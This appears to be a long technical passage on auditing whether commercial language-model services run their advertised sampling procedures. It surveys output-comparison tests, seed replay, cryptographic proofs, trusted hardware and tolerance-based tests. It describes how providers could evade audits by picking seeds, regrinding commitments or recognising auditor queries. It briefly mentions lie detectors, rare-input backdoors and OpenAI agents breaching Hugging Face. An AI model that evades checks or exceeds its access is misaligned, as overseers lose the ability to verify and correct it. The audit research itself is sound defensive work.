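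Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also gave 100 outputs from each sampler to a program that looks for bugs in SQLite by altering test scripts and running them. The tests produced from masking's scripts reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 33.7% for the MCMC version that favours uncertain positions. Among the three MCMC versions, though, those with better coverage had a larger estimated divergence from the target. The differences were small, and the experiments used one model and one prompt for each of two software libraries, so this is only a hint that the closest sampler is not always the most useful.

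### Why constraints are easier to audit than rewards

A parser can decide whether a text is valid, so nobody has to trust a reward model or choose beta. One invalid output refutes the claim, but validity alone is a weak check because masking always passes it.

Z is also much easier to estimate, because it is the share of base-model outputs that are valid. In the SQLite task, 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were valid, which puts Z between about 0.05% and 1.4% with 95% confidence. About 25,000 draws would narrow the uncertainty in log Z to roughly 0.2 nats and yield about 100 valid outputs, each an exact sample from the target. Rejection sampling is too slow for everyday generation, so Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues left it out of their comparison, but an auditor has to do it only once per prompt.

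For masking, the auditor can also compute each output's importance weight, p0(y|x)/q(y), by multiplying together the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens at each step. In the two-token example, the weight is 0.1 for AB and 1 for the other two outputs, and the average under masking is Z, or 0.55. From these weights, the auditor can calculate that the divergence from masking to the target is 0.553 nats, without waiting for repeated outputs. For the MCMC versions, q is intractable, but the auditor can still compare their outputs with the exact samples, for instance by length or by the kinds of command they contain. If the base model produces valid text only once in a billion attempts, exact samples are impractical to obtain and the auditor has to estimate Z indirectly, as with a reward.

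## Does the deployed service run the stated procedure?

Researchers ran the samplers in the previous section from code on their own machines, so those results are evidence only about link (a). A commercial service may run something different, even if the provider intends to follow its stated procedure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes one such case. To choose each token, Claude's software finds the most probable candidates and then draws one of them at random. On some chips it used a fast, approximate method to find these candidates, which should have made mistakes only among the least probable ones. After a change to the sampling code in late August, it sometimes dropped the most probable token.

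The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, reversed the change for that model on 4 September, and later switched to an exact method. Its evaluations missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The postmortem also describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration at first, and 16% in the worst hour. At the lower rate, an auditor who collected 100 outputs would have had a 45% chance of getting none from the wrong servers.

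### Comparing two sets of outputs

An outsider can send the same prompts to the service and to a reference implementation, then compare the outputs. A test that must catch every possible difference needs far too many outputs for long text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead use a test that is sensitive to the differences they expect in practice. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for a similarity score k is

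(average k within the reference outputs) + (average k within the service's outputs) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, outputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. Only outputs for the same prompt count as similar. The similarity score that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two responses have the same token.

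To set the threshold, the auditor can shuffle the outputs between the two sets, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The observed value is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. This permutation procedure needs no extra outputs. Simulating the threshold instead can give more power, but requires fresh reference outputs.

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD for a prompt is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference in how often the two distributions produce that token at that position. Suppose a provider says it runs an exact sampler for the two-token example but runs token-by-token reweighting. The first position contributes 0.050 to the MMD and the second 0.012. The MMD is zero, however, for the sampler that never produces AB but matches the target's share of each token at each position, even though its total variation distance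 from the target is 0.211. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for two different distributions.

They tested it by having models continue 25 Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten outputs per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were not. A kernel that counts only identical responses lost power quickly as responses grew longer, because repeats became rare.

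They then audited 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and flagged 11 of the 31. Some endpoints were further from the published model than a different model would have been. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its responses to at least one prompt were noticeably less varied than the reference's. A lower temperature could cause that, but the test cannot identify the cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

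### One output per prompt

A provider that notices someone sending the same prompt ten times could answer those requests with the advertised model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* therefore sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and compares each response with 100 outputs from the reference model.

The auditor scores each output by its average log-rank. At every position, the auditor ranks the vocabulary by the reference model's next-token probabilities and takes the logarithm of the rank of the token that appears. The score is the average of these logarithms over the response, so text made up of the model's top choices scores low. For each service output, the auditor then records the fraction of reference outputs that score lower, breaking ties at random. If the service matches the reference, these fractions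 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in simulation-based calibration. The auditor checks this with a Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted fractions and evenly spaced values.

In the experiments, an altered model answered a share of the requests. The table gives power at the 5% significance level, averaged over shares from 0% to 100%, so a test that could not detect the change would score about 0.05. The MMD test used the same number of service outputs, ten for each of ten prompts.

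| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden prompt that removes safety limits | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither the rank test nor MMD reliably detected 8-bit weights. The rank test was better at detecting changes in temperature and in top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Of the changes tested in these experiments, those two are the closest to a fault in decoding itself.

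As in simulation-based calibration, opposite errors on different prompts can cancel out in the pooled ranks.

On real services, the rank test rejected two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B in 96% and 99% of trials. MMD rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B in every trial, but only because that service left out the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the rejection rate to 21%.

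### Mixed traffic and honest differences

A provider can make detection harder by altering only some of its traffic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed outputs from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with outputs from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version produced 20% of the outputs, the power of the MMD test fell to about its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 even when every output came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues had reported that MMD performed well against 8-bit weights with similar prompts, so the evidence conflicts on how well it detects them.

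The test loses power when the service departs from the stated procedure on only some requests. If the service alters a fifth of its outputs, every difference in frequency shrinks to a fifth of its size, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many outputs. In the two-token example, suppose the stated procedure is exact and the auditor compares the share of outputs that start with A. The auditor needs about 150 outputs from each source to detect a service that always uses token-by-token reweighting, and about 3,600 from each if the service uses it for only a fifth of requests.

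Honest providers can fail an audit too. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD between two deployments of the same model can be quite large, even with a reputable provider. They also asked several services for greedy output, in which the model always picks its most probable token. Over 100 prompts, none of the services' responses exactly matched those of a local copy of the model. Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. These small differences can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can change all the text after it.

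In the rank-test experiments, running the same Llama model on a different graphics processor produced false alarms in 9% of trials with the rank test and 14% with the MMD test, when 5% would be expected. A failure rate slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and an auditor should run the test on several honest deployments before applying it to a service.

### When the reference is best-of-n or SMC

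All of these experiments compared services that use ordinary sampling. The tests remain valid when the stated procedure is best-of-n, sequential Monte Carlo or MCMC, because they need only independent outputs from each source. But each reference output then costs much more. With 64 particles and one output per run, the rank test's 10,000 reference outputs require 640,000 responses. At 500 tokens each and $3 per million tokens, these cost about $1,000. Gao and colleagues' design needs only 250 reference outputs, or 16,000 responses, which would cost about $24. The rank test needs fewer calls to the service because it uses many reference outputs, so it is worth using only when those outputs are cheap.

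These samplers' output probabilities also cannot be computed, so the auditor cannot rank tokens by them. The rank test is still valid with another score, such as the base model's log-rank or the reward.

Ranking responses by reward works particularly well for best-of-n. Suppose a provider advertises best-of-16 but runs best-of-8 to halve its costs. If no two responses have the same reward, the service's response will on average outscore a third of the reference outputs instead of half. These fractions are the same for any prompt, base model or reward, and about 25 prompts are enough to detect the substitution 80% of the time at the 5% level. With 100 reference outputs per prompt, the test takes 40,000 base-model responses. The auditor should also use a second score, because ranking by reward cannot detect a fault in the mix of responses within each reward level.

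Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities, where providers offer them, the strongest software evidence about which model a service runs, but they may not show how many candidates it drew. A best-of-n service could return the base model's log-probabilities for the winning response. These would match the reference model's apart from rounding, whether the provider had drawn one candidate or a hundred.

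### Replaying the generation

Recorded randomness gives much stronger evidence about individual tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes Token-DiFR, in which the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. It relies on a common sampling method in which, at temperature 1, the software adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its stated probability, but once the seed fixes the noise, only one token can be picked.

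The auditor runs the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and recreates the noise from the seed. At each position, the auditor adds the noise to each token's log-probability and finds the token with the highest total. The score is that total minus the total of the token the service returned, so it is zero when the two tokens agree. The auditor caps very large scores. In the two-token example, both first tokens have a log-probability of −0.693. If the noise is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, the sampler must produce B, and a service that returned A would get a score of 0.8.

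Rounding can change the winner when two totals are nearly equal, so an honest service's score is not always zero. In practice, more than 98% of tokens agree. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages of honest deployments. The next table gives the approximate number of tokens needed for near-perfect detection with few false alarms. For the larger model, the honest deployments included two types of graphics processor, which made their scores vary more.

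| Fault | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 1,000–5,000 | Detected, but no figure given |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault in the table. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug in which the software ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the two most probable. The auditor could detect this bug from the average score on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but had to give more weight to rare, large scores on the larger Qwen model with mixed hardware.

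Exact regeneration is a simpler alternative, but it tolerates no rounding differences. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025), each checker regenerates a random segment of the response. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token response took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the whole response. The method requires identical hardware and software, which few outside auditors could arrange.

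Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the provider's sampling code and a way to set the seed. Without control of the seed, an auditor can still replay greedy requests on open models. That would catch an honest mistake in the model or the prompt format, but a dishonest provider could serve greedy requests properly and cheat on the rest. Greedy requests also involve no random draw, so replaying them does not test that step.

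Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, a version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it confirms only that the right model processed the text. A provider could generate the text by any method, run it through the right model afterwards, and pass.

### Who chooses the seed?

A provider that can choose the seed can bias the outputs and still pass a replay. It could generate 16 responses from 16 seeds, return the one with the highest reward, and report only that response's seed. Every token would match on replay, even though the provider had run best-of-16 and described it as ordinary sampling. To prevent this, either the auditor must choose the seed or the provider must commit to it before seeing the outputs.

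### Replay beyond ordinary sampling

Karvonen and colleagues did not test grammar-constrained decoding or speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. They expect each form of speculative decoding to need a slightly different verification algorithm and possibly extra records from the provider, and they propose an algorithm for one form. For samplers with no convenient formula, they suggest adding small random errors to the model's raw scores, running the sampler about 1,000 times, and counting how often it produces the returned token.

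Neither their work nor the work on the two output tests covers reward-guided decoding, SMC or MCMC. Token-level guidance looks like the easiest extension. The auditor would add the logarithm of the guide's score to each token's log-probability before adding the noise.

For best-of-n, the provider would also have to supply the text of every candidate, because the auditor cannot reliably recreate the losing ones from their seeds. A single rounding difference changes the rest of a response. If 99% of tokens agree, an independently regenerated 500-token response has less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. With the texts, the auditor could replay each candidate, recompute its reward and check that the provider returned the one with the highest reward. This check would also need a tolerance, because rounding could change the winner when two rewards are almost equal.

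For SMC, the record would also need to show which particles the sampler copied at each resampling step and the random numbers that determined those choices. For MCMC, it would need each proposal, the position where it started and the random number that decided whether to accept it. The auditor would have to run the model on every particle or proposal, so checking one response could take dozens or hundreds of passes.

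### Cryptographic proofs

Replay requires the auditor to have the model, but a cryptographic proof can be checked without it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it, which anyone can check without running the model. These proofs have quickly become faster to generate. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took about 2,600 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. By November 2026, Solberg needed only 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of 4,096 tokens (*Sable*, 2026).

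The systems differ most in how they treat the random draw.

| System | What it proves about token choice | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Every random draw, from a seed the client helps to set, and the stopping point | 41–50 times the computing time of the same tokens | Proves an integer version of the model |
| FlashProve | By default, one token, which must be the most probable | 71–93 times the time to process the same text as input | Does not check random sampling |
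| FlashProve-Next | Random draws and format constraints, on a sample of tokens | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Nearly half the tokens may break the rule |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Greedy choice only | 1,259 seconds for one 70-billion-parameter run | Usually misses a single faulty part |

Sable comes closest to covering what an audit of sampling needs. The seed depends on a random number from the client, the prompt, the weight commitment and the decoding settings, so the provider cannot choose it freely. The provider could still refuse requests until a client's number produced a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests counting refusals. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Proofs for the tested models are 106 to 477 MiB and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

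Sable proves that a specially defined integer model, rather than the original, produced the text. The integer model's most probable token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions on a standard text collection. It also never produces a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as probable as the most probable one. If the most probable first token has a probability of 0.9, for example, the integer model cannot produce a refusal whose first token has a probability of 1/10,000. The original model would occasionally produce that refusal, and it might be common under a reward-tilted target. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

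Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it does not check random sampling and would not detect that the provider had cut a response short.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) provides proofs about the floating-point computation that services actually run, while keeping the weights hidden. To reduce the work of proving, it covers only a random sample of the computation and of the generated tokens. With the default settings, it guarantees only that fewer than half of the tokens broke the sampling rule. This is enough to catch a provider who sends the whole request to a cheaper model. It does not rule out a provider choosing the first ten tokens of a 500-token response, which are only 2% of the tokens but can decide whether the response is a refusal. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proving about 6.6 times as much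 work. Song also explicitly excludes the case where a provider searches for a favourable value of the random number it contributes.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, likewise prove only part of the computation. Their 70-billion-parameter run had 163 parts, of which they proved the first, the last and three chosen at random. If just one of the 161 parts between the first and last was faulty, it had a 3 in 161 chance of being chosen, or 1.9%. If the provider's own commitments determine the selection, the provider can keep changing them until the selection misses the fault. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require the random choice to come from outside the provider, after it has fixed its commitments.

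None of the four systems has a version for reward-guided decoding, SMC or MCMC. For best-of-n, the provider would have to prove every candidate, every reward and the final comparison. Sable can already prove several equal-length responses together, but it has no reward model. Proving 16 candidates of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents each would cost about a dollar, not counting the proofs of their rewards. Song suggests that a separate commitment could cover content from another model, which might be a way to include the reward model.

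### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run code in a protected area and produce a signed record of exactly which code and weights they loaded. The record can cover a best-of-n or SMC program as easily as ordinary sampling, so this approach does not need a new proof for each kind of sampler. It also adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and a 16% longer wait for the first token, though they tested only ordinary generation from an 8-billion-parameter model.

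The auditor must be able to match the signed record to published code, and must trust the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that this means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys and firmware, and that the approach does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves Claude on both, and the token-selection fault described in its postmortem came from a bug in the TPU compiler. A signed record of the program would not have revealed that fault, because Anthropic was running the program it meant to run.

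## How would the tests combine into one audit?

No single test covers both the method and its deployment, so an auditor has to combine several. Suppose a service claims to sample from the reward-tilted target with beta = 0.2. The base model and the reward model are public, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The service runs a chain like QAlign's and returns the last state.

### The order of the tests

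1. Make the claim testable. The provider states the number of steps, the prompts covered, any forced or banned tokens, and the largest distance from the target that it allows. The auditor fixes the tests and sample sizes before collecting outputs.
2. Study the target. The auditor scores base-model responses and works out what exact draws would cost. Here, rejection sampling needs at most exp(5), or 148, responses per exact draw. One exact draw for each of 1,000 prompts would cost at most about $220, at 500 tokens per response and $3 per million tokens. If beta were 0.05, the ceiling would be 485 million responses per draw.
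3. Test the service's outputs against the target, starting with the slope of the reward, then lengths, openings and refusals. After that, compare the outputs with exact draws or, if those cost too much, run a Stein test.
4. Test the reference implementation against the target, using its internal trace.
5. Compare the service with the reference implementation and replay some of its outputs.

Step 3 comes early because it tests the advertised result directly. If the service fails this test, the later steps help find the cause. The likely cause is the method if a reference implementation fails in the same way, and the deployment if it passes.

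The first four failures in the table are faults in the stated procedure, and the last is a departure from it. "Partly" means the test detects only some forms of the failure.

| Test | What it needs | Wrong slope | Dropped modes | Wrong lengths | Unconverged chain | Different code in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the reward | Outputs, base-model draws, reward model | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
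| Weighted shares of lengths, openings and refusals | Outputs, base-model draws, reward model | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stein test with small edits | Outputs, base probabilities, reward model | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Comparison with exact draws | Outputs, affordable rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chains from different starts | Reference implementation | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
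| Bounds on log Z | Internal weights, exact draws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Service against reference | Outputs from both | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replay from seeds | Seeds, model, sampling code | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dropped modes are the hardest failure to detect when exact draws require too much compute. If the base model rarely produces a mode, the weighted shares miss it too, and the auditor has to guess the missing mode and start a chain there.

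### Why exact equality is the wrong null hypothesis

Given enough outputs, a test of exact equality rejects almost any sampler that stops after a finite number of steps or candidates, so the verdict depends on how many outputs the auditor can draw. In the two-token example, soft best-of-100 is 0.004 from the target. A test on the share of outputs ending in B would pass it about 94% of the time with 1,000 outputs, but would reject it 80% of the time with 135,000 outputs and almost always with a million.

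Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, show that standard Stein tests have this problem. Their version rejects only if the Stein discrepancy exceeds a chosen radius by more than chance would explain. The auditor can set the radius to allow, for example, a small share of arbitrary contamination. But their proofs cover continuous data, and the radius can't be interpreted as a total variation distance.

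The auditor must also decide who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the sampler is within the tolerance, a small sample favours the provider. To certify the claim, the auditor should instead presume that the sampler is outside the tolerance and require evidence that it is within it. Suppose the share of outputs ending in B must be within 0.05 of the target's. Certifying soft best-of-100 with 80% power takes about 820 outputs, while certifying soft best-of-10, whose share is 0.040 from the target's, takes about 15,000.

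### A test with a built-in tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount. The auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and a function scores each response from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. In an audit of sampling, the baseline could be the reference implementation and the score could be the reward.

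The test is a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier pairs of scores, tries to give baseline scores higher values than current ones. Each new pair, b from the baseline and b′ from the current model, multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance and φ always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The auditor rejects if the wealth reaches 20. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If it is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1. The wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check after every batch. This distance never exceeds the total variation distance between the models' outputs, so a rejection is also evidence that the total variation distance is greater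 than ε.

To try the test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on unsafe responses and saved ten corrupted versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. On unaltered models, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Repeating a standard two-sample test after every batch instead gave a false alarm rate of 8.3% for two of the three models, but that is only 2 of 24 runs for each.

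They chose tolerances by measuring differences that an auditor might accept. Changing Llama's sampling settings gave a difference of 0.0038, and adding worked examples to a translation prompt gave 0.0072. The largest tolerance, 0.076, was the distance from Llama to a version trained to refuse less. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts per run, the test detected all five models they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. At the highest tolerances, it consistently detected none.

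An auditor of sampling should not copy the first of these choices, because the two settings had temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2, and the audit is meant to detect unannounced changes of that kind. The translation rule is also unstable, since it gave a tolerance of 0.0604 for a larger Llama model, about eight times as high.

The test can also miss departures well above the tolerance, ε. Suppose the auditor compares exact two-token draws with token-by-token reweighting and scores whether each response starts with A, which gives a distance of 0.158. With ε = 0, the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.025 per pair even for the best network, because large bets lose heavily when they are wrong. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes about 120 pairs. With ε = 0.05, the wealth shrinks, and the test rejects at most 5% of the time although the distance is three times the tolerance. The paper's guarantee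 of eventual detection doesn't apply here because it assumes that the network's gains exceed the tolerance. For a single rate, an ordinary confidence interval for the difference is easier to interpret.

### From a distance to a consequence

A tolerance is easier to defend if it is based on the harm a departure could do. Suppose the target gives a dangerous answer to a medical question once in 10,000 responses, and the provider's customers would accept twice that rate. A total variation distance of 0.01 allows the rate to rise from 0.01% to 1.01%, which is 101 times as high. At a million responses a day, that is 10,100 dangerous answers instead of 100.

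A low KL divergence can also be misleading. If the sampler differs from the target only in this rate, its divergence to the target is 0.037 nats, less than the 0.053 nats for token-by-token reweighting. A bound on total variation distance alone would have to be 0.0001 or lower to guarantee that the rate at most doubles.

Testing for the harmful event directly is better. If 1.01% of outputs are dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with a 3% chance at the target's rate. Distinguishing the target's rate from twice that rate takes roughly 90,000 outputs.

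Plain sampling is impractical for the much rarer events that Parulekar and Liu studied. When they compared estimators on very small models, the best one depended on which error was penalized more heavily, and a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. An auditor has to apply this with care, because overestimating the service's rate is the cautious error, but overestimating the target's rate would excuse a harmful service.

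### Prompts, multiple tests and planted faults

Every prompt has its own target, so the results apply only to the prompts tested or to the population the auditor randomly drew them from. A random sample of coding requests, for example, supports no conclusion about medical questions. If 300 random prompts all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of prompts in the sampled population would fail. If the test catches only 80% of faulty prompts, up to about 1.25% could be faulty. The auditor can add prompts chosen because a fault seems likely, such as those where both a refusal and an answer are plausible, but should report those results separately.

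Running eight tests on each of 50 prompts gives 400 chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each test at 0.0125%. Each test then needs about 2.8 times as many outputs to have the same power as a single test at 5%. Pooling the prompts reduces this to eight tests and 1.6 times as many outputs per test, but opposite faults on different prompts can cancel. Richter and colleagues suggest the same correction for an auditor who wants a separate tolerance for each behaviour, which their test does not otherwise allow.

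To measure the power of the whole procedure, the auditor can plant faults in copies of the reference implementation. One copy might use twice the advertised beta, another might omit the length ratio, and others might stop the chain early or use faulty code for only a fifth of requests. Someone who does not know which copies are faulty then runs the audit on these copies and on some correct ones, which are included to measure false alarms. If the audit detects a fault in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its power is 56% to 94%, so even 20 trials give only a rough estimate.

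High power against planted faults may not carry over to other faults. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of lie by language models and measured how often a detector rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. Guessing would score 0.5. With the most data and access, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. Extra training data often lowered the score on other kinds. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects only rare inputs.

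### A provider who recognises the audit

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper by Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), proposes that a regulator pose as an ordinary customer and test continuously, because a provider may treat queries differently if it recognises them as an audit. Ordinary prompts spread over time are harder to single out, but if the provider still recognises them, the results show only how it treats the auditor. Continuous testing can also catch faults that an honest provider introduces after passing an announced audit.

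The betting test suits this kind of monitoring, but it reacts more slowly over time. While the service behaves correctly, the wealth falls by a factor of about exp(ε) per pair. With ε = 0.0038, 1,000 uneventful pairs reduce it from 1 to about 0.02, so it must then grow by a factor of about 900, instead of 20, for the test to detect a later fault. The auditor can restart the test periodically, as long as the error rates of all the restarts total at most 5%.

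More queries may not help an auditor who sees only outputs. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on swapped responses, a detector given only a classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Text carries far more information than a yes or no, so this limit may be less severe for language models.

### What providers disclose in 2026

Several providers have given outsiders more access this year, but mostly for purposes other than this kind of audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A test done then cannot show what the production software does later.

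In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Access also varies between evaluators. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

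OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says it may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of internal alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Goyal and colleagues describe a narrower case, in which three outside researchers investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could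 not query the main model involved.

The announced subjects of these assessments include alignment, safeguards, monitoring and the pace of AI research, but not the distribution a service samples from. The format could still suit an audit of that distribution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's stated claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors records of computing use as well as access to the model. Auditors could use those records to check whether a service that advertises best-of-16 generates 16 candidates per request.

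### When the reward model is secret

If the provider can choose the reward freely and keep it secret, almost any sampler satisfies the claim to sample from a reward-tilted target. Rearranging the target formula gives a reward, beta × log(q(y)/p0(y|x)) plus a constant, that makes the claim true for any sampler q that can produce every response the base model can. With beta = 1, for example, token-by-token reweighting samples exactly from the target whose rewards are −0.262 for AA, 1.124 for AB, −0.916 for BA and 0.470 for BB. The provider must therefore commit to a particular reward before the audit. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the reward model and score texts that the auditor submits, which would be enough for the slope test and importance weighting.

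Without the provider's help, the auditor can try to infer the reward from behaviour. Take one response from the service and one from the base model, and shuffle them. If the service samples from the tilted target, the probability that y is the service's response and y′ the base model's is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/beta))

Z and the base probabilities cancel, leaving only differences in r/beta. The auditor therefore cannot separate the reward's scale from beta or check an advertised beta on its own.

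In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) fit a formula of this form to pairs of 20-token responses. One response in each pair came from a base or fine-tuned model and the other from a version trained further to avoid toxic text. They model the reward as a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of weights. They update this distribution in five rounds, each with new pairs.

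For a model with a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed with each round. Its uncertainty was also greater for inputs unlike the training data, so an auditor could tell where not to trust the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the inferred reward. The reward from the first round produced repetitive text that drifted off topic, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. In the conference version, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) also apply the method to helpfulness.

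The narrowing of the distribution is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, because more data would narrow it even if the true reward were not a weighted sum of these features. The training result is stronger evidence, but training on a reward can reduce toxicity even if that reward doesn't match the original. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the known reward was a single toxicity classifier.

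This method recovers the reward that best explains what the service does, which may not be the one the provider intended. An auditor can use it to check consistency by inferring the reward from half of the prompts and running the slope test on the other half. A clear failure suggests that no single reward of the assumed form explains the outputs. If the provider had promised a reward of that form, the failure would count against them. Otherwise, the real reward may be more complicated than a weighted sum.
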